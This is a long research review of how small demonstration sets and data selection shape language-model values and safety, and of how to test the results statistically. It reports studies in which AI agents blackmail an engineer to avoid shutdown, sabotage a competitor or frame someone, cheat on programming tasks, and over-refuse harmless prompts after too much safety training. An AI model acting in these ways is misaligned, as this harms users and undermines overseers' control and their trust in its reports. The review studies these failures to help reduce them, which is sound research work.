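Ivison and colleagues report a clear case of lost ability outside the chosen targets. When they selected from Tülu 3 using the Arena Hard prompts as targets, the score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in a range of very different languages, was 49.4, compared with 68.8 for balanced random choice. The score for judged conversation rose from 72.4 to 84.5, so a developer who tested only conversation would have missed the loss.

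Balancing the sources protects small groups only if the source labels match the groups that matter. Two large collections make up most of the Tülu 2 pool. In the 326,000-example comparison, drawing equally from every source raised the programming score from 25.7 to 32.2 and the AlpacaEval score from 33.9 to 43.2. But it lowered the TydiQA score from 55.3 to 50.7, presumably because it included fewer examples from the sources that help with languages other than English.

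### Skills, not values

The language-model comparisons above measured knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, reading, instruction following and how favourably a judge assessed the answers. None measured refusals of harmful requests, respect for privacy or any other value. The closest to a test of values was TruthfulQA, on which the models trained on the subsets in Shen's comparison all scored between 41.4 and 43.7. Ivison and colleagues state that they did not analyse the safety of their models, but note that popular training mixtures often include safety data.

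Some of the pools are also poorly suited to detecting such an effect. For example, the WildChat data that Xia and colleagues used contains only non-toxic user messages, so it has few examples of how an assistant should answer a harmful one.

These methods could discard demonstrations of refusal. RDS+ selects examples similar to its targets, so if no target involves a harmful request, nothing in the method favours keeping refusals. A quality score may be higher for a long, helpful answer than for a short, correct refusal. How often either happens is unknown, because a selected set could lose every refusal in the pool without scoring lower on any of these tests.

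## How few demonstrations can change a model's behaviour?

Other researchers have fine-tuned a model on a small set of demonstrations, which they wrote or collected, and measured the change in its behaviour directly. These studies give a rough idea of how small a useful set can be, and they show how much the change depends on the responses. We can't use them to rank selection methods, because they don't compare a designed set of prompts with a random one.

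### Eighty answers

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) changed the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 80 question-and-answer pairs. They chose eight sensitive topics, such as health, relationships and terrorism, and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each. On human appearance, for instance, the model should treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology, and ten targeted topics on which the model had done badly. A professional writer wrote the answers, each 40 to 340 words long.

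Training on well-written text might improve a model regardless of the values the text expresses. To check this, the researchers trained control models on 100 passages from sources such as books and Wikipedia, with a similar spread of lengths to the demonstrations. They then asked every model 40 new questions on the eight topics. Human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it.

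The models trained on the 80 answers scored higher than both the original and the control models, and the improvement grew with model size. Their answers were also less toxic, according to an automatic scorer. The control models' toxicity fell in between, so good prose accounts for part of that reduction. By topic, average ratings rose from 3.04 to 4.23 on relationships and from 2.38 to 3.58 on political opinion, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism.

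The researchers found no similar question in the training set for 34 of the 40 test questions. They suspect the model drew on pretraining text that already expressed the intended attitudes. The test was still fairly close to the training, since both used the same question-and-answer format.

The figure of 80 is not a measured minimum for teaching values. In early trials with the largest model, Solaiman and Dennison found that punctuation, response length and success in answering the question mostly levelled off at around 60 examples, so they set the initial size at 70 to be safely above that. These are measures of form, and a model may learn the form of an answer well before the attitude behind it.

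The quality of the writing also mattered. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself. Her answers were substandard, and so were the resulting model's. The researchers noticed that the model's answers also tended to be more biased, but they did not investigate why.

### A thousand examples, thirteen of them about safety

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) created LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and wrote or adapted the other 250. People who compared responses to 300 test prompts rated LIMA's as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also generally preferred LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

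Only 13 of the demonstrations showed the model rejecting all or part of a harmful request and explaining why. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA responded safely to 24, including six of the ten with malicious intent. For example, it refused to give out a celebrity's address. But when a user planned to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended a drug and began to explain how to give it. It failed mostly when the malicious intent was implicit.

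These counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. Six safe responses out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues also report no comparison with a model trained without the 13 examples, so the safe behaviour may have come partly from pretraining or from the polite tone of the other 987 examples.

Their other experiments used a smaller LLaMA model, with ChatGPT grading the helpfulness of responses from 1 to 6. Increasing the number of filtered examples from the forum site Stack Exchange up to 16-fold did not improve the grade, but a model trained on 2,000 filtered examples scored half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered examples. The unfiltered set serves as something close to a random baseline. Most of the filters apply to the answers, removing those that are too short, too long, poorly rated or written in the first person. Training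 on Stack Exchange data also gave better results than training on wikiHow data, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The researchers attribute this to Stack Exchange's greater variety, though they acknowledge that the two sources differ in other ways.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

To explain these results, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment training only teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, because it only has to teach the model to use a style it can already produce.

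LIMA's training set contained no conversations with more than one exchange, and in test conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 example conversations and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty examples are unlikely to have taught the model how conversation works, so it probably learned most of that ability in pretraining.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no precise meaning in the hypothesis. Its supporters have therefore offered three quite different kinds of evidence: that a few examples, changes to a few parameters, or a well-designed prompt can adapt a model. The paper proposes a clearer definition using algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that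 produces it.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that alignment training changes only style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gives evidence against this. The paper separates the superficial part of what an aligned model has learned and adds only that part to the original model. This made the model safe and non-toxic on the paper's tests, but it still did worse than the fully aligned model on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods.

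That result also gives developers a reason for caution, because if a superficial change is enough to pass a safety test, passing it is weak evidence that the model has learned when and why to refuse. LIMA's mistake with the neighbour's dog is the kind of failure to expect from a model that has learned how a refusal sounds but not when one is needed.

### A few hundred refusals, and too many

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how behaviour changes with the number of safety demonstrations. They started with 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. They randomly sampled the safety prompts from questions people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

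Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on standard tests of general ability did not noticeably decline. Randomly chosen prompts were therefore enough to produce a large effect at this scale.

But with 2,000 safety examples, or about 9% of the training set, the model gave unnecessarily cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that one reason was a shortage of such prompts in the training data.

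The same thing could happen in the privacy example if every demonstration declined a request for an address. More refusals, however well written, would only reinforce the rule "always decline". Correcting that rule requires prompts where the right response is to share the address. The feature-targeted set in *Qwen-Scope* produced this kind of improvement.

Developers still face this trade-off. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

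The wording of the prompts also affected what the models learned. Bianchi and colleagues compared training on questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", with training on the same requests phrased as instructions to write a guide. Models trained on the questions complied with unsafe instructions more often. An equal mixture of the two forms worked about as well as instructions alone. A model can fail to apply what it learns from one form to the other unless the demonstrations include both, even if a designer might consider the difference irrelevant.

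### Correct conduct and the reasons for it

The most detailed evidence about responses comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In its tests, a model acts as an autonomous agent in a fictional organisation and can advance its goal through serious misconduct. In one test it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and in the others it can sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

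The researchers blame a gap in the training data. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tools. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

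The researchers first tried to fill the gap by generating about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios very similar to the tests, keeping only those in which the assistant behaved correctly. Training on these 30 million tokens reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved correctly in both sets, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often in the new one. The best version of the new set cut misconduct to about 3%.

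| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, conduct with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row describes a very different dataset, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In the published example, a security architect at an electricity grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why people with knowledge of the grid should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The assistant never faces a temptation of its own and has no tools, yet 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of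 test-like scenarios.

The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice also did better overall on an automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour than models trained on about 30 million or 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The pattern was similar in the released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like the test can hide a problem from the test without removing it.

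To build the advice set, Claude drafted each user's message and revised it to be more realistic. It was then instructed to write a response that followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Finally, it rewrote the response with the relevant section of the constitution in view. When the messages were not revised, misconduct rose to 2%, a change within the margin of error. When the responses were not rewritten, it rose to 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

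The experiments do not isolate the effect of giving reasons. The extra instructions also called for openness and respect for rules, and the final rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the explanation. The comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens has a similar limitation, because the two datasets differ in both their situations and how Claude wrote the responses. The results do show that responses with the same correct action can differ greatly in what a model learns from them.

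The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large collection of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own responses and is rewarded for the better ones. But training on documents and stories took far more text than training on demonstrations. One collection that reduced blackmail from over 60% to 25% contained over 300 million tokens.

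The study's authors acknowledge that their experiments used mainly Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, that the tests cover a limited set of failures, and that other companies' models may respond differently.

### Does the training need to be broad?

Kutasov and colleagues also tested variety in reinforcement learning. Their basic training tasks covered many topics, but nearly all had the same form, with a harmful request or an attempted trick in the user's message and little or no system prompt (the developer's background instructions). For the varied version, they kept the user's messages and added longer, more diverse system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task. Mixing in these tasks made performance on the misconduct tests improve slightly but significantly faster during training. Because the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts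 together, the result doesn't show which change mattered.

This supports varying the features that are supposed to be irrelevant, as *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends. Varying them also takes little work, because the user's requests can stay the same.

A larger experiment at OpenAI suggests that good behaviour can generalise far beyond the subjects used in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues defined fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They generated conversations that test these traits in twelve fields, from medicine and law to games. Each conversation had its own criteria for scoring the model's response. They replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement-learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that received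 the same amount of normal training.

The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and beneficial behaviour, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. On the 16 tests that use data from real users, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

In another run, the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another model, trained without health or science conversations, improved on health tests. A set of demonstrations may therefore not need to cover every subject in which a value applies.

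The health conversations still tested traits through many kinds of conflict and uncertainty, so the result is no evidence that a hundred versions of one medical question would do as much. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that scores on different alignment tests were only weakly related across 13 OpenAI models, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. This was more than chance would produce, but it suggests that a gain on one kind of test does not guarantee a gain on another.

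In one comparison, difficult prompts alone were not enough to improve a model's behaviour. The researchers trained two models on the same conversations, rewarding one for beneficial behaviour and the other for general helpfulness and following instructions. The first improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests, while the second did not improve significantly on any.

A drawback of the training was that the model refused more often. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversation and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. But refusal does not explain most of the benefit. When the researchers looked only at cases in which neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

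Instructions to act as a bad source of medical advice also had less effect on the new model. Its average score on five health tests fell by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary model. Both models responded about equally well to instructions to be a careful medical adviser.

Because this was reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own responses and a grader scored them. The results support using varied situations and good criteria, but they do not show how many written demonstrations would have the same effect.

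### Counting examples and counting tokens

"A small dataset" can mean few examples or little text, and the studies look quite different on the two measures.

| Study | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and Dennison | 80 | at most about 36,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,000 | about 750,000 |
| Bianchi and colleagues, safety examples only | 500 to 1,000 | at most about 510,000 |
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice | about 3,000 | 3 million |
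| Kutasov and colleagues, first test-like set | about 10,000 | 30 million |

Some of these figures are estimates. The first token count is based on all 80 answers having the maximum length of 340 words, with four tokens to every three words. The figure for Bianchi and colleagues is based on their limit of 512 tokens per example, but most of their safety examples were probably much shorter. The number of advice conversations is based on each being about as long as the published one, roughly a thousand tokens.

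The advice data was small compared with 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, but it contained four times as much text as LIMA's training set and more than 80 times as much as the set of 80 answers. It is therefore not evidence that a few dozen demonstrations can prevent an autonomous agent from misbehaving. The tasks were also very different. Solaiman and Dennison wanted better answers to direct questions, while Kutasov and colleagues wanted a model to behave well despite incentives not to, in long scenarios unlike its training.

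Even within one dataset, the number of examples can be a poor measure of how much text a model trains on. The 200 wikiHow articles make up a fifth of LIMA's examples but nearly half its tokens. The number of examples also leaves out repetition. LIMA's developers chose versions of the model that had trained on the whole set five to ten times, and so had processed roughly 4 to 7.5 million tokens.

When a developer relies on human writers, the cost depends largely on the amount of text. One person writing 2,000 words a day would need more than three years to produce three million tokens, which is about 2.25 million words. Anthropic could produce that much because Claude wrote it. People still have to decide what the responses should be like and check whether the model has followed those instructions, but they do not have to write each response.

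### What this means for choosing prompts

A log determinant or coverage score calculated from the prompts alone would be the same for the advice set before and after the final rewriting, even though one version left misconduct at 19% and the other reduced it to about 1%.

The privacy example suggests why giving reasons could help so much. The six demonstrations in the covering array could not rule out five wrong rules, because their responses only shared information or declined to, without explaining why. In an emergency, the response could give the address and add that the assistant would normally need the person's consent, but that her life may be in danger. This explanation includes the two features that matter, so a model that learns from it could rule out all five wrong rules. Explanations in responses might steer a model much as the explanatory documents did in Li and colleagues' cheese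 experiment.

A similarity-based method might also have chosen the wrong situations. If a developer had used the misconduct tests as targets, a method such as RDS+ would probably have preferred the test-like scenarios, because they look much more like the tests than advice to a security architect does. With enough data, training on those scenarios gave good results on the targets but worse results on the wider assessment. A feature map that recorded the ethical conflict in each situation, as well as its surface form, might have shown how closely the two sets were related.

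The choice of prompts still matters. The safety examples with too few harmless look-alikes and the questions that taught little about instructions were both poorly chosen, and better responses would probably not have fixed either problem. But the largest measured differences in these studies came from changing what the responses contained or what the training rewarded.

A developer with limited expert time therefore has to choose between writing more demonstrations and taking more care over each. In 100 hours, experts could write 200 responses at half an hour each, or spend about four hours on each of the 24 that identify a two-feature rule in the privacy example. No study has tested this trade-off directly, but it is a practical reason to design a small set carefully even when a larger random set would cover the same cases.

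## Should the set be chosen at once or in rounds, and how should it be tested?

Experts with time for 24 careful demonstrations could write all of them before any training, or they could write eight, train the model, see what it does and then decide on the next eight. Statisticians call the second approach sequential design, and machine-learning researchers call it active learning. The machine-learning researchers usually train on the demonstrations so far, score the remaining prompts by how informative each now looks, send the highest-scoring ones to the experts, and repeat.

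### What a round teaches and what it costs

Choosing cases in rounds helps most when the best next case depends on earlier answers. Suppose emergencies vary in severity from 0 to 128, and experts would share an address only above some threshold. Seven evenly spaced cases, fixed in advance, narrow the threshold to an interval of 16, while seven chosen one at a time, each in the middle of the remaining interval, narrow it to an interval of 1. The advantage shrinks if experts disagree about cases near the threshold.

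Developers teaching a value often know the right answers already, but they have to train the model to find out which rule it will learn from the demonstrations. They therefore learn mostly about the model in each round.

Choosing demonstrations in rounds takes more computation than choosing them all at once. Bhatt and colleagues chose a one-step design because active learning requires a new training run, and a new pass over the whole pool, for every batch. One run on 30,000 of their prompts took about nine GPU-hours, and one on 45,000 took fifteen. If developers build a set in ten equal rounds and retrain from scratch each time, they do 5.5 times as much training as a single run on the final set. Continuing from the previous round's model takes less computation, but *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026) warns that it often makes the model generalise worse, especially in early rounds, when each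 batch changes the training data most. With a few dozen demonstrations, each run is short, and the larger burdens are testing the model and keeping experts available between rounds.

Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* that choosing in rounds can be worth the extra work. In each round, they picked 1,000 questions based on how a small "student" model was doing. A stronger "teacher" model wrote a new question and answer based on each one, and they then retrained the student from scratch on all the data collected so far. On four sets of mathematics and logic problems, choosing questions at random took 33% to 100% more data to match the best method.

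### Uncertainty and near-duplicates

The most common way to choose the next batch is to take the prompts for which the model's uncertainty is highest, but this can fill the batch with near-duplicates. For example, if the model's uncertainty is high for emergencies without consent, the eight privacy requests chosen may all be versions of the same ambulance call.

In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) found that choosing a batch by individual scores produces redundant examples and sometimes does worse than random choice. Their method scores the whole batch by how much its answers would together reveal about the model's parameters. Suppose two equally likely rules differ only on emergencies without consent. Two such emergencies score one bit each when counted separately but only one bit together, because the first answer settles which rule is right.

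Bhatt and colleagues also tried uncertainty scores, computed once from the starting model. Most did not reliably beat random choice, and results did not always improve with more data. When they chose the prompts on which the model had least confidence, the score on the BBH reasoning test was 40.33 with 20,000 prompts, 38.28 with 30,000 and 41.04 with 45,000. They blame redundancy, although they did not measure it. Adding an uncertainty term to facility location, their best coverage method, lowered its score on the MMLU knowledge test from 47.63 to 46.26.

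Kessler and colleagues found the opposite. Selecting by uncertainty worked best overall, and two methods that also aim for diversity did little better than random choice. They suggest that selecting for diversity may amplify the noise in generated data. Another possible reason is that the teacher wrote a new problem from each chosen one, which would have made near-duplicates less alike. Experts who answer the selected prompts as written would not add that variety.

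### Adding cases around failures

A compromise is to train on a small covering set first, look for failures, and add demonstrations around them. This takes only two or three rounds, and the first set can be chosen without guessing what the model will find hard.

In the privacy example, the six requests in the covering array failed to rule out five wrong rules of the form "share if A or B". If the model learns one of these, "share if the message is long or the asker gives a name", it gets 37.5% of requests wrong, so the chance that ten random tests all miss the problem is less than 1%. The tests might show, for example, that the model wrongly gives an address in reply to a long message from a named person when there is neither consent nor danger. Adding that request to the demonstrations, with a refusal, rules out all five wrong rules, though a different failure might have ruled out only some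 of them. Seven demonstrations are then enough, where the fixed design needed twelve, but the developers have to run tests and judge the answers.

Adding the failed case by itself may not be enough for a real model. *LoopTool* (2025), which trains models to use software tools, reports that reusing failed cases unchanged often helps only marginally. It instead generates new cases with a similar structure and limits how alike they can be. *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (2025) generates examples from individual errors and from broader patterns across errors. *Differences That Matter* (2025) mixes the new cases with the original training data so the model doesn't overfit to isolated examples.

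If most of the failures involve wrongly shared information, the added demonstrations will mostly be refusals. Pairing each refusal with a similar request that deserves help reduces the risk of the over-caution that Bianchi and colleagues saw.

Once developers use a failure to choose the training set, it can no longer serve as an independent test, as Kutasov and colleagues showed by training on scenarios similar to the test. Developers can also fit a test without training on it, by trying many sets and keeping the one that scores best.

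*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies this problem in AI agents that reuse their benchmarks. It measures an improvement as the share of tests that only the new version passes, minus the share that only the old version passes. Suppose a new set of demonstrations fixes 18 of 400 tests and breaks 6. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about 1% of the time. But if developers tried 20 sets that were only as good as the old version, with independent results, at least one would look this favourable about 20% of the time, so the winning set needs a new test.

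### Choosing with a held-out set

Some methods use a sample of the target situations to choose the training data, which is legitimate as long as the final test uses different examples. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) gives an efficient way to do this.

They want to know how much training on a pool example x would reduce the loss on a held-out validation set. The direct method takes one training step on x, measures the loss on the whole validation set, and repeats this for every example in the pool. Let g_x be the gradient of the loss on x, g_V the average gradient on the validation set, and η the size of the step. A small step on x lowers the average validation loss by about

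η g_V · g_x.

The formula is symmetric, so a small training step on the validation set lowers the loss on x by about as much as the same-sized step on x lowers the validation loss. One short training run on the validation set can therefore score every example in the pool at once.

The pool has 36,864 examples and the validation set has 1,024. The method first trains a model on 4,096 random pool examples. After each pass through them, it briefly trains a copy of the model on the validation set at a tenth of the usual learning rate. It then scores each of the other 32,768 examples by how much its loss differs between the model and its copy, and averages the scores over four passes. Scoring takes about 65,000 loss calculations per pass, while the direct method would take over 33 million.

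Jain and colleagues fill half of the final set with the highest-scoring examples and half with random ones, because a score estimates the value of adding one example to a random set and so becomes less reliable if the whole set consists of top scorers. The half-random sets did better than sets of only top scorers in three of the five instruction-tuning experiments and worse in the other two. Short examples tend to get extreme scores, so the researchers sort the pool into ten groups by length and take equal numbers from each.

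They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on sets of 1,024 to 8,192 examples, with a separate test set of 10,000 and ten runs per result. It had a lower test loss than random choice in all five experiments, including one in which the pool and target came from the same collection, though the gain there was small. In some cases it helped as much as doubling the number of examples. It also beat LESS, except in one experiment where the pool contained nothing from the target collection.

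The method suits pruning better than choosing prompts, because it needs a response for every example in the pool. Its validation set is also large for this purpose, since a developer who already had 1,024 expert responses to the target situations could train on them directly. The experiments measured how well the model predicted reference responses, which may not show whether it acts on a value.

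When there is no held-out set, *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) evaluates each training example against the others in its batch. Leaving the example out of its own evaluation matters because even a wrong response agrees with itself. In tests with deliberately corrupted labels, methods that didn't leave it out lost more accuracy than random selection did.

### Randomising, repeating and blocking

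Comparing two ways of choosing demonstrations is an experiment, so Ronald Fisher's principles for agricultural trials apply to it. Experimenters should randomise whatever they aren't comparing, such as the order of training and which expert answers which prompt. If the best writer among the experts answers all the prompts in the designed set, that set may do better because of the writing rather than the design. Ideally, the experts also don't know which set a prompt belongs to.

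Repeating a training run shows how much results vary by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, then repeated the training with only the random seed changed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured from single runs. In a separate comparison, training on 15,607 examples selected for the structure of their reasoning gave a score of 69.5, and training on the same number chosen at random gave 69.0.

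Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference between two methods. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

2 [(1.96 + 1.28) σ/Δ]²

runs. With σ = 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment, a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per method and a difference of 3.2 points takes 40. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, whose 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Other measures behaved differently across the same seeds. The model reasoned in Greek every time, but the share of answers missing the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Developers therefore have to measure the variation in the behaviour they care about, and can't borrow a figure from an accuracy test.

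A test needs to repeat the selection of examples as well as the training, because luck in either can affect the score. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measures the two sources of variation separately for randomly chosen pretraining text. For a model with 1.34 billion parameters, scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 points across selections and 0.41 across training seeds. For one with 3.33 billion, the figures were 0.45 and 0.09. If a method always picks the same set from a given pool, the selection can be varied by drawing a new pool for every run, as Jain and colleagues do.

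Blocking means making comparisons within similar groups. In the privacy example, both methods could choose four demonstrations from each of five topics, such as medicine, work and family disputes. The developers would then compare the two models topic by topic. A consistent two-point lead would be easy to see this way, but a test on pooled scores could miss it, as may have happened in Xia and colleagues' comparison.

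The models should also receive the same amount of training. Jain and colleagues trained every model on 1,024 batches of 16 examples, which meant sixteen passes through a set of 1,024 examples and two through a set of 8,192. The same number of steps can still involve different amounts of text, so developers should also match response lengths or set a budget in tokens.

### Varying several components together

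A designed set usually differs from a random one in several ways. For example, its responses might include explanations, and some of its demonstrations might be exceptions to the rule. Removing one component at a time can misrepresent what each contributes, as these invented test scores show.

| | No added exceptions | Added exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| **No explanations** | 60 | 62 |
| **Explanations** | 65 | 85 |

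Removing the explanations from the full set costs 23 points and removing the exceptions costs 20. Those losses add up to 43 points, although the two components together raised the score by only 25. Most of the benefit comes from the combination. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, measures such joint effects with a difference of differences, which here is

85 − 65 − 62 + 60 = 18.

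A factorial design tests every combination of components, so it needs 2ᵐ training sets for m yes/no components, or 16 for four. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) halves this to eight by using the other three components to decide whether to include the fourth. The eight sets separate each component's own effect from all the two-component effects, but they mix the two-component effects with one another in pairs.

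Joint effects are harder to measure than single ones. In a two-by-two plan, it takes four times as many runs to estimate the difference of differences as precisely as a component's average effect. With σ = 4.4 and three runs of each set, the standard error of the difference of differences is about 5 points, so an effect of 18 points would be clear but one of 8 would not. Even single effects can be too small to detect. *From Intent to Improvement* (2026) removed the components of a dataset-search system one at a time and averaged the results over nine combinations of subject and model. The largest effect on the trained models was a loss of 1.85 points, slightly too small to rule out chance.

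### Matched pairs

Developers learn more from a test score if they know which feature of a request changed the model's answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed that experts edit test cases slightly so that the correct answer changes. In the privacy example, one version of a message could say that the person has collapsed and an ambulance is looking for her house, while the other could say that a friend wants to send her a card. The rest of the message would stay the same, and neither version would mention consent.

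Such pairs need controls in which the edit should make no difference. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has a model rewrite moral dilemmas with one irrelevant detail changed, such as the weather or the time of day. Without these controls, a model that reacts to any edit could look as if it had understood the edit that matters.

The table shows which rules pass three kinds of pair, where passing means answering both requests correctly.

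| Rule the model has learned | Danger added, no consent | Danger added, with consent | Time of day changed, no consent or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decline | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Always share | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Share only with consent | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Share only in danger | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Share with consent or in danger | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Scoring by pairs is stricter than scoring by single requests, because a model that always declines gets half the requests right in the first kind of pair but passes no pairs. The second kind detects a model that has learned to treat danger as the only reason for sharing.

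### How many tests a claim needs

If a model fails in a share p of situations, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%. So if a model passes 299 independent tests, developers can exclude a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. The rule of three, a common approximation, puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 3/n when no failures appear. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the warning that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk.

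| Failure rate to exclude | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one test fails, the number of tests needed to show that the failure rate is below 1% rises from 299 to 473. Showing that one model is safer than another takes many more. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts for each model.

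The limit applies only to the distribution the tests came from. Suppose one privacy request in a hundred is an emergency without consent, and the model mishandles half of these emergencies. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, and it has a 22% chance of passing 299 random tests. Establishing the same limit for emergencies would require 299 tests drawn from emergencies alone. A clean result on one distribution also does not limit the failure rate on another, because the failures may be concentrated in situations that the tests almost never include. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks may still resemble deliberate attacks, which that sample of ordinary use does not represent.

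The tests must also be independent, and paraphrases of one scenario are not. For families of m related prompts whose results have correlation ρ, the usual correction divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 300 prompts in twelve families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 tests count as only about 88 independent tests. The limit on the failure rate then rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for formal reports. Sampling several answers to one prompt has the same problem, because it measures how the model varies on that prompt without testing a new situation.

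### Holding out whole families

Similarity between prompts matters even more when some are used for training and others for testing. Suppose developers write 40 scenarios, make ten versions of each, and randomly set aside a fifth of the 400 prompts for testing. Almost every test prompt will have several other versions of the same scenario in the training set. A model could pass by remembering, for example, that the ambulance crew gets the address, without having learned anything about danger in general.

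It is safer to assign each scenario, with all its versions, to either training or testing. Matched pairs stay together for the same reason. The families should also differ in more than wording. If every training scenario involves a medical emergency, held-out families could include a house fire, a threat of violence and a lost child. Kaur similarly recommends reporting success rates for attack families that developers have held out, alongside those for familiar ones.

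Developers who work in rounds need three groups of families: one for finding failures, one for choosing between candidate sets, and one left untouched until the end. The number of families in the last group limits what they can claim about new kinds of situation. If the model passes every test in twelve independently drawn families, they can say with 95% confidence that it would fail in fewer than about 22% of such families. Lowering that figure to 1% would take 299 families, again with no failures.

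## What would a coverage guarantee mean for specifying values?

A coverage calculation can establish that every prompt in a pool is close to a demonstration. Value specification asks for more, because it has to fix the intended behaviour in situations that nobody listed. Getting from coverage to intended behaviour takes four premises:

1. The situations that matter lie in the space that the demonstrations cover.
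2. Situations that are close in that space call for similar conduct.
3. The demonstrated responses are right.
4. The model extends each response to nearby situations and changes little elsewhere.

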